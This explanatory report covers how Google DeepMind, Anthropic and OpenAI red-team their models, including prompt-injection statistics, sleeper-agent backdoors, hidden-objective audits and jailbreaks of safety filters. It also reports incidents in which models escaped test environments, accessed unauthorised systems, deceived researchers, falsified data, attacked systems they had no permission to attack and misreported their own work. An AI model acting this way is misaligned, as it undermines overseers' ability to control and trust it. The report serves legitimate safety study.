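The average success rate across the six comparisons fell from about 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated the attacks that used random text, but it barely affected the tree method on the calendar tool.

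Another result shows most clearly why testing needs adaptive attacks. Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, the team tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. The researchers acknowledge that if they had stopped there, they would have thought the new model much safer than it was.

A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, cut the tree method's success rate on Gemini 2.5's calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could block legitimate requests, such as a user asking the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. The researchers also suspect that the warning works better in their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one further action from Gemini, than it would against longer attacks.

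The tests have other limits. They mostly used text, and the team trained and tested Gemini 2.5 with the same families of attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would resist a new one. The tests also excluded the extra safeguards in Google's products. Shi and colleagues report on only two of the many tools they tested and leave out attacks that trigger payments. They say the general trends were the same, but outsiders cannot check this.

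The team influenced Gemini, since Google trained the model on the team's attacks. But the researchers write that they did not influence the choice of the final model "beyond the normal selection process". Like Microsoft's red team, they could improve a product but could not veto it.

### Carlini's reasons for leaving

Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update*, two months before the Gemini paper appeared, that he was leaving Google after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, where he would continue his research on adversarial machine learning. He had joined Google Brain, an AI laboratory that Google later merged into DeepMind, after finishing his doctorate in 2018.

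He says that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and not much time. He also says that papers should be written to inform scientists of the results, without the tone of a press release or the hedging of a legal document.

Carlini says that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined. He exempts his colleagues and immediate managers from the criticism. He says he managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say", though to outsiders he seemed to have no trouble. A researcher with less standing might have given up without anyone outside knowing.

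Carlini chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so his account does not show which papers ran into trouble, who objected, or whether DeepMind blocked the papers or only delayed them. The reviewers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing result, or they may have been worried about users' security. The account also gives only one side of a disagreement, and Carlini was about to join a competitor when he wrote it. Still, it is signed and first-hand, which is rare on this subject.

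He had also considered starting a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence large models before their release. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers, and thought they agreed with him about publishing safety research. But he admits that he received some special treatment, and he does not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. His advice is "Never trust a company completely." His move is therefore good evidence of what a sought-after researcher could negotiate in 2025, but not of what an ordinary Anthropic employee may publish.

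### DeepMind's publication rules

On 1 April 2025, four weeks after Carlini's announcement, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's summary of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The delay applied to work that DeepMind considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

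The most serious allegation is that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Researchers told the Financial Times this, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. All these articles summarise a single newspaper investigation, so they do not confirm one another. Carlini's account supports the claim that approval had become harder to get, but he does not mention an embargo or the suppression of unflattering results.

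Companies have good reasons to review papers before publication. A paper that contains a working attack on Gemini could help criminals before Google has protected its users. Coordinated disclosure customarily allows 90 days for a fix, which may be too short for a complicated flaw. But Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that some attacks on AI have no simple fix. Requiring every flaw to be fixed before publication could therefore keep some research secret indefinitely.

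Competition is also a legitimate concern. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, and published it for anyone to use. One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing that paper now. Carlini accepts that companies will keep their methods for building better models and products to themselves, but he objects to treating safety as a competitive advantage. The Gemini paper shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from commercial methods, because it describes both a weakness in Google's model and a training method that a rival could copy.

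Review can also make a paper more accurate. For example, the 94.6% success rate on Gemini 2.5's calendar tool applies to a model without the safeguards in Google's products, and a reviewer who insisted that the paper say so would help readers. But none of these reasons justifies withholding a sound result because it makes Google look bad.

DeepMind has continued to publish attack research. The Gemini paper came out a month after the Financial Times story and reported unfavorable results for what was then a new model. Google DeepMind's *Publications* lists a September 2026 paper on hidden backdoors that can steal other users' data. These papers are evidence against a general ban, but they can't settle the allegation about suppressed papers, which wouldn't appear on a publication list.

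DeepMind's position within Google has changed since then. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that it would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. Neither the engineers nor the spokesperson addressed whether the six-month delay still applies.

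Google also planned to move a 90-person "AI responsibility" team out of DeepMind that month. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. It would join the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared the move would harm their work.

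## Anthropic: a red team inside the policy department

Anthropic, the company Carlini joined, expects its best-known red team to publicise what it finds. The Frontier Red Team studies how Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could help someone who wanted to cause serious harm. In 2025 the team belonged to the policy department, under co-founder Jack Clark. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leaders. The red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also closer to technical security and research.

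Logan Graham, who leads the team, told Goldman that a traditional red team protects a company from outside attackers, while his protects society from the company's own products. Most of the team's work is therefore testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has also had a smaller group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, that attacks the company's safety methods.

### A small team with a large budget for salaries

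Graham has run the Frontier Red Team since November 2022. He has a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and advised the British prime minister for the two years before he joined Anthropic. The team had 11 people in December 2024, when Sam Schechner profiled it for the Wall Street Journal, and about 15 in September 2025. The CV Graham submitted to Congress for a December 2025 hearing also lists 15 researchers, plus "dozens of external contractors". The contractors may therefore outnumber the employees, but Anthropic has said much less about who the contractors are.

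More recent figures combine the red team with other groups. In March 2026 Anthropic merged it with two other research groups, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the total at around 30 people. Unless the other two groups were very small, the red team had not grown much since the autumn.

Its members include a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Keane Lucas, who presented the team's hacking research at the DEF CON security conference in 2025, is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. Graham told Goldman that the quality he most wants is "craftiness". He also described the people who join as more "AGI-pilled" than most, meaning that they expect AI models to keep getting better. That is reasonable to look for in people whose job is to anticipate dangers, but it could also mean that nobody on the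 team is inclined to argue that an alarming test result overstates what a model can do.

Anthropic advertised for three kinds of recruit in 2026, each at $320,000 to $850,000 a year. The top of that range is about four times the top salary Google offered its red-team engineer in New York, although Anthropic's range probably covers more senior people. Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and doesn't ask for the doctorate that Google preferred or the publications that DeepMind favoured.

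The advertisement for hacking specialists, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, does ask for deep expertise in cybersecurity and strong programming skills. Experience of finding and exploiting software flaws is an advantage but not a requirement, with the same weight as experience of working with policymakers or a record of building demonstrations that explain technical ideas. The recruit might set AI attackers against AI defenders in a simulated network, and would then turn the results into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public. Neither Microsoft nor Google asked for anything like this in its red-team advertisements. Anthropic wants people who can break into a system and explain to policymakers why it matters, a rare combination that may partly explain the pay.

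### From testing Claude to studying the world outside

In early 2025 the team was mainly measuring Claude. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of tests on four model releases. Many were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a competitor breaks into a system to steal a hidden code. On Cybench, a public set of these exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The team also wrote some new exercises to check that Claude was not relying on answers it had seen in its training data.

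Capture-the-flag exercises are much simpler than a real break-in, so the team also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon on simulated networks of about 50 machines. Claude could not get through these networks by itself. An Anthropic researcher and academic partners then developed Incalmo, a toolkit that lets a model give simple instructions while software carries out the details. With it, Claude and other companies' models carried out a simulated attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. The collaboration gave Anthropic a more realistic test and the academics a result about current models. Claude's success depended on Incalmo, so a capability score needs a description of the tools the model used.

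The team's scope has since widened a great deal. The blog that Anthropic started for the team in August 2025 has posts about a shop that Claude ran in the company's office and an experiment on how much Claude helped employees operate a robot dog. In December 2025 the team reported that two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 had found flaws worth a combined $4.6 million in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The following month it published work with a US national laboratory on defending critical infrastructure. In these last two projects the team used Claude, among other tools, to study how AI in general affects other people's security. It has also used Claude to find flaws in widely used software.

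Anthropic's other two job advertisements extend this further. The *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* builds autonomous AI systems that behave like an adversary, along with agents that can detect and disrupt them. The *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* focuses less on sudden catastrophes and more on what happens as AI spreads through business and social life. One suggested project is to look for signs that people are using models to build movements that depend on social control. That project calls for sociology as much as hacking, and few security departments would consider it red teaming.

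Anthropic's current web page, *Frontier Red Team*, gives the team's mission as speeding up "coordination around AI safety" by producing evidence of new risks and building prototype defences. It lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, while the older blog lists biosecurity instead of national security. The new wording may simply be broader, but the team's most consequential known finding was about biology, so it would be useful to know whether those tests have moved elsewhere.

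The testing has caused harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published under the Frontier Red Team's name, reports that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Google forbids its red teamers to touch real customer data. A company has to build a comparable rule for a model under test into the test environment, because the model chooses its own next step.

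### How a bioweapons test delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a controlled trial suggested that the model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic held the model back for ten days. Bloomberg Businessweek published a version of the episode in May 2025, based partly on an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. TIME later reported it too, and the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises TIME's account.

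The result mattered because of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels according to the harm they could do. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be neither reliably useful nor more detailed than what a search engine would find. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. Every model Anthropic had released was at level 2 or below. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached level 3, Anthropic would have needed stronger protections, and until they were ready it would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

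Anthropic described a trial of this kind, probably the same one, in its March 2025 post. Anthropic employees and outside participants worked on a written exercise about acquiring a biological weapon. Some used a recent Claude model, and others had only the internet. Some of the outsiders used a preview version that was less likely to refuse harmful requests. The groups with the newest models seemed to do better, but even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Outside experts disagreed about how worrying the model was.

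The trial can show that Claude raises a novice's score on paper, but the policy's criterion is whether it "significantly" helps that person to build a weapon. Before these results can lead to a decision, someone has to judge whether a better plan that would still fail counts as significant help.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that senior members of the safety team raised the alarm in a message to Amodei. It does not say whether they belonged to the red team. Five red teamers, who were at a conference in California when they heard, went through the results for hours in a hotel room without reaching a firm conclusion. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped them run more tests, and Amodei joined by video.

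The red teamers offered to work through the night, finish in 72 hours and keep to the release schedule. Amodei says he told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job", and had them take longer. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The two accounts differ on some details. TIME reports a ten-day delay and places the conference in Santa Clara, while Bloomberg Businessweek reports a brief delay and places it in Santa Cruz. A week of testing could easily have led to a ten-day delay.

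The testers had offered to save the launch date, but the chief executive chose to delay. The story about the 72 hours comes from Amodei himself and flatters him. Even so, the episode is better evidence of a red team's influence than anything public about the teams at Microsoft or Google. A worrying result reached the top of the company within days, during a funding round that valued the company at more than $60 billion, and led it to postpone a product.

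It does not show that the team could have stopped the release, because the later tests were reassuring and nobody had to choose between a finished product and a red team that still objected. Anthropic's March post, published less than a month after the release, does not mention the delay. It presents the team's work as helping the company "move faster, not slower", because agreeing on tests and thresholds in advance lets it develop new models with more confidence. This is plausible, but it is also a message a company would want its investors to hear.

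A few months later, the team's findings changed the conditions of a release and not just its date. Goldman reports that the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections as a precaution. The company tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and blocked answers that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

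Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that large advances in capability now have to get past the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The red team is not on that list, so its power still depends on whether those people listen to it.

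### Evidence and advocacy

Clark told Goldman that putting the team in the policy department was a "very intentional decision", because its evidence was meant to guide both the company and public debate. Policy staff talk to governments every week, so a finding about hacking can reach officials without first passing through a product group. The team has also worked with governments on testing. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, examined Claude in a classified setting because Anthropic's own staff could not properly test for nuclear secrets.

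Publishing is part of the team's job, which gives it an advantage over the DeepMind researchers who told the Financial Times about six-month embargoes. Graham said the team had "worked out a bunch of kinks" about what is too sensitive to release, and it has published some unflattering material. At DEF CON, Lucas described how Claude invented fake codes in hacking contests and drifted into musing about the philosophy of security.

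But the same people also test the product and make the company's public case. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, told Goldman that the arrangement probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington and shows how talk about safety "doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official, thought companies known for safety and openness help write the rules and win the most valuable contracts. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has gone much further, accusing Amodei of frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Clark said he expected the team's work to lead to a far larger market for AI, but that safety was the main motive.

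Graham's appearance before Congress in December 2025 shows how closely the two roles can mix. The House Committee on Homeland Security had invited Amodei, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), but Graham testified. The committee's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), quotes him describing his team's job as building "an early warning system" for serious risks from AI. He explained how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate an estimated 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. He also reported that, by his team's measurements, models had failed most basic hacking tasks two years earlier and were now beating people in some competitions.

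He then asked for government testing of models, better sharing of information about attacks, and more investment in tools for defenders. These requests follow fairly directly from his team's work. He also praised the Trump administration's support for AI infrastructure and urged Congress to keep advanced chips away from China. His team can measure how well a model hacks, but those measurements don't show whether export controls would slow China down, or at what cost. On export controls he was speaking for Anthropic, though his role running the tests gave his words authority. In July 2026 he again argued publicly, this time for safety standards across the industry (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*).

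The publicity is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. Amodei has argued for years that AI is powerful and dangerous, so a report that Claude has become alarmingly good at hacking supports the company's argument and may also impress customers. A red team at a company with a different message might struggle to publish the same report. Publishing evidence that Anthropic's own protections failed is a harder test of its openness. The July 2026 post about the three break-ins reported such a failure, so it is stronger evidence of openness than several posts about what Claude can do.

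In March 2026, Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team with the groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy to form the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Clark became Head of Public Benefit, and Sarah Heck became head of a separate Public Policy team, whose subjects include export controls, according to Anthropic. The red team still reports to Clark, but the company's lobbyists formally no longer do. The Institute's stated purpose is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning. The 2026 job advertisements still place the red team in the "Policy organization", either because they predate the change or because nobody updated them.

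Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test would be whether Anthropic puts its business second when its own policy team raises a legitimate national security concern. The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts slightly in the company's favour, but it was a small sacrifice.

### Testing the company's own safety methods

In January 2024, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and two colleagues announced the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Its task was to attack the techniques Anthropic uses to make Claude behave well and the evaluations meant to show that those techniques work. The announcement followed *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Hubinger led and Graham co-authored. The researchers had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour,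 so a company relying on it could have believed it had fixed a model that was still dangerous.

In March 2025 a larger group of Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators, including Hubinger, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted to know whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was.

One group planted the flaw in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people are supposed to prefer. The group wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It trained Claude on the documents to teach it the biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. Claude also exploited biases left out of the second stage, which suggested that it had learned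 a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model and not just a list of tricks. The group also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four other teams then investigated the model. They did not know its aim or how the first group had trained it, and had to look for worrying behaviour and explain the cause. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer would.

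The three teams with fuller access found the hidden aim, but the fourth team did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training documents, provoking odd answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret.

The most valuable part of the design was keeping the investigators ignorant of what they were looking for. People who know what they are looking for can easily persuade themselves that their method would have found it anyway. The exercise was still easier than a real investigation, because the training data contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. A flaw that arose by accident might not be described in the training data at all. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so its failure could have been due to bad luck or less suitable skills as well as poor access.

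Still, the result should worry anyone who relies on outsiders with a normal account to check a company's claims. Most academic researchers have the same access as the fourth team. Anthropic has more recently given some outside evaluators, including METR staff, much deeper access.

Anthropic now describes this work as part of its wider Alignment team. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, that team both trains Claude to be honest and harmless and tests whether the training has worked. People may go easy on their own methods, and one safeguard is to have other employees review the results. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. The report's internal reviewers, Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler, did not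 write it but did work for Anthropic.

Anthropic is also automating some of its red teaming. In October 2026 it compared an automated system with outsiders who had competed for rewards by trying to get past its biological weapons classifiers, which block dangerous conversations. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. If this holds for other protections, Anthropic will need fewer people to search for jailbreaks and more to decide what the system should attack.

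In the same update, Anthropic reported less progress on the work closest to Hubinger's original task. It had tested its arguments that Claude is safe using models with planted flaws, as in the auditing exercise, and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It then withdrew the goal in its existing form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

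## OpenAI: inside teams and recruited outside testers

Several groups inside OpenAI test its models. The company has also recruited outsiders since early 2022, when it asked experts to attack its image generator DALL-E 2, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). The outsiders bring knowledge that OpenAI's staff may lack, such as virology or regional politics. But OpenAI decides whom to recruit, which version of a model they see, how long they have it and, for tests before release, what they may publish.

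### What the inside teams cover

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes the internal tests in detail, including those for jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models to resist attacks and to test them afterwards. A model trained this way might learn only to recognise GPT-Red's usual attacks, so half the prompts in the basic jailbreak tests came from a different attacker, whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Google DeepMind, by contrast, used the same families of attack to train and test Gemini 2.5.

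In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated that attackers would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's figure is probably more useful to customers, because a real attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

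Other tests measure dangerous capabilities under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two thresholds, High and Critical. One test has 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a warning level of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored about 56%, or 63% if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry and Critical in hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. In December 2025 the company had advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity.

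The alignment tests check whether a model stays within the limits of its task. OpenAI wrote one of them after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved while attempting very difficult hacking exercises. The testers gave the models similar exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a system the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledges that this result covers only two planted systems and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

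### Who decides on release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decision. The testers' role is therefore advisory, as it is at Microsoft and Google.

Their results still affect how OpenAI uses and releases its models. Because of Astra's rating in hacking, OpenAI needed safeguards even to use the model internally. It encrypted copies of the model, tightened staff access and paused any work that did not comply. Before the release, OpenAI announced that at first only a group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

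Later in September, OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

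The cancellation is stronger evidence of testers' influence than Anthropic's ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the results stayed bad and OpenAI gave up the launch. It is less clear who made the decision, or whether the testers had asked for it. OpenAI was also under pressure over safety from its own employees, and it was already selling a new-generation model, GPT-6 Astra. A company with nothing else to sell might have weighed the same results differently.

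### The Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join a standing Red Teaming Network. Until then it had mostly recruited outsiders one project at a time before major launches. It wanted chemists, lawyers, anthropologists, linguists, and specialists in child safety and finance, among many others. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant subject and could not have conflicts of interest, but they did not need experience with AI.

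OpenAI picks members for each project, so they do not test every model, and a member might work as little as five hours in a year. Five hours may be enough for a chemist to see that an answer about a toxic compound is dangerously accurate, but it is not much time to find a flaw that appears only after a long series of attempts.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it was using "red team" for a broad range of work, including open-ended exploration of what a model can do. It said it was looking for clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurances.

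### How OpenAI runs an outside test

Four OpenAI researchers describe the method in the white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It starts with choosing threats, because that determines which experts the company needs. For each area, the organisers ask what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural sciences, hacking, and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and bias mattered more.

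OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities, since they know the model and have seen the early results. Outside experts can then add to these priorities. However, if nobody at OpenAI has thought of a danger, the outside team may also have nobody qualified to recognise it. Open-ended testing reduces this problem. For instance, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature discovered that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's voice.

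The organisers then choose which version of the model the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | It is harder to use and may not show its full abilities |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | It differs from the product customers will get |
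| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether the combined protections work | Systems that detect and punish misuse may be missing |
| After release | How the real product behaves | Customers already have it |

A thorough test needs several versions of the model, and usually several groups of people. Refusals in the finished product can hide what the model knows about viruses, and the raw model has no safeguards for a jailbreak specialist to break. None of the four versions gives testers access to the model's internal workings, which Ahmad and colleagues say could be useful for other kinds of assessment. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the only team that missed the planted flaw was limited to sending prompts.

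Testers also receive instructions and access to the model. OpenAI often lets them explore freely when it wants to discover new risks, but it may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the form of the report when it wants to check a known risk. API access lets testers automate their attacks, while the ordinary chat window shows them what a user would experience. A third option is a special platform that displays several answers side by side, with set questions about them.

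These choices affect the results in ways readers of the final report might not notice. A tester using a chat window cannot easily try the same attack a thousand times, so they will probably miss an attack that works once in a hundred attempts. Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for that rating. This format works well for a single bad answer, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it will have to change for long conversations and for models that operate other software.

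### From a tester's prompt to a repeatable test

After testing, OpenAI decides whether each worrying answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, the company has to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. It then uses some of the findings to build automated tests, which it can run cheaply on later models.

Testers found ways to make DALL-E 3 produce misleading, sexual and self-harm images, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. In the product, a language model rewrites each user's request before DALL-E 3 generates an image, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model refused the bad requests or made them safe. Testers also noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to start studying whether one model could encrypt a message that another could read.

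Findings also sometimes lead to a fix before launch. Testers of an earlier DALL-E system got past its filter for sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

The main weakness of this process is that OpenAI judges what counts as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. If the company decides an answer was acceptable, the finding is unlikely to become a test for later models.

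Ahmad and colleagues also warn that testers may suffer psychologically from reading harmful material, that a newly discovered jailbreak could leak, and that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, testers also need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The white paper recommends that companies pair red teaming with "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it reveals, though OpenAI itself set the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

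### Pay and confidentiality

OpenAI pays members of the network for their time on each project. Members can still publish their own research, but they test under non-disclosure agreements, and some projects remain confidential indefinitely.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes parts of the fuller contracts OpenAI has with organisations that assess its models before release. OpenAI offers to compensate all of them, either with money or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. Compensation never depends on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

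The excerpted terms tightly restrict what assessors can publish. An unreleased model's answers are confidential, as is any work an assessor produces by using it. Assessors may publish for noncommercial research or education, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews these reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one excerpt, protection for most other confidential information ends after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The contract terms are also confidential, so assessors could not have disclosed them without permission.

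OpenAI gave a similar account in 2025 when the Future of Life Institute asked how outsiders had tested its o3 model. Anyone who tests a released model independently can publish without approval. Publishing results from before the release requires OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards. An assessor can therefore repeat a test after launch and publish any flaw that is still there. But the contract lets OpenAI keep private a warning that it received before launch and did not act on, which the public would need to see to judge the release decision.

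OpenAI has allowed substantial reports to appear under these terms, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. It has since made separate agreements with assessors who work inside the company.

### Three kinds of outside assessment

In its 2025 account, OpenAI divides outside assessment into three kinds and treats red teaming as separate from them. It now defines red teaming more narrowly, as attacking particular safeguards and collecting data for new tests.

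In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to test a model. Before the launch of GPT-5, several groups tested its ability to carry out long tasks autonomously, deceive, hack and plan laboratory work. The groups testing hacking and biology skills received versions with and without safeguards. Some groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

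In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's experiment without repeating it. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To estimate what a malicious user might achieve, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outside groups have the equipment for this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing results with reviewers and collecting their recommendations. It changed the experiment in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Reviewers can catch a bad design, but they still have to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

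The last kind is probing by subject experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology specialists a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. This brings in practical knowledge that a fixed list of questions would miss, but experts may be poor judges of what a beginner finds difficult. Specialists also disagreed about what the results meant in Anthropic's trial, even though participants there attempted the task.

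### How long the testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

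OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before release was more than two weeks. This is compatible with the newspaper's account, since other evaluators may have had much less time. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks for its own model but would not name the evaluators.

Very short tests continued in 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could send large numbers of requests and read the chain of thought on only two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra showed signs of test awareness in about 41% and 51% of samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour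 were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI's point about automation has some merit, since nobody could have run one scenario 10,000 times by hand in three days. Automation helps less with the next step, when a person has to read the unusual results, think of an explanation and design a new test to check it.

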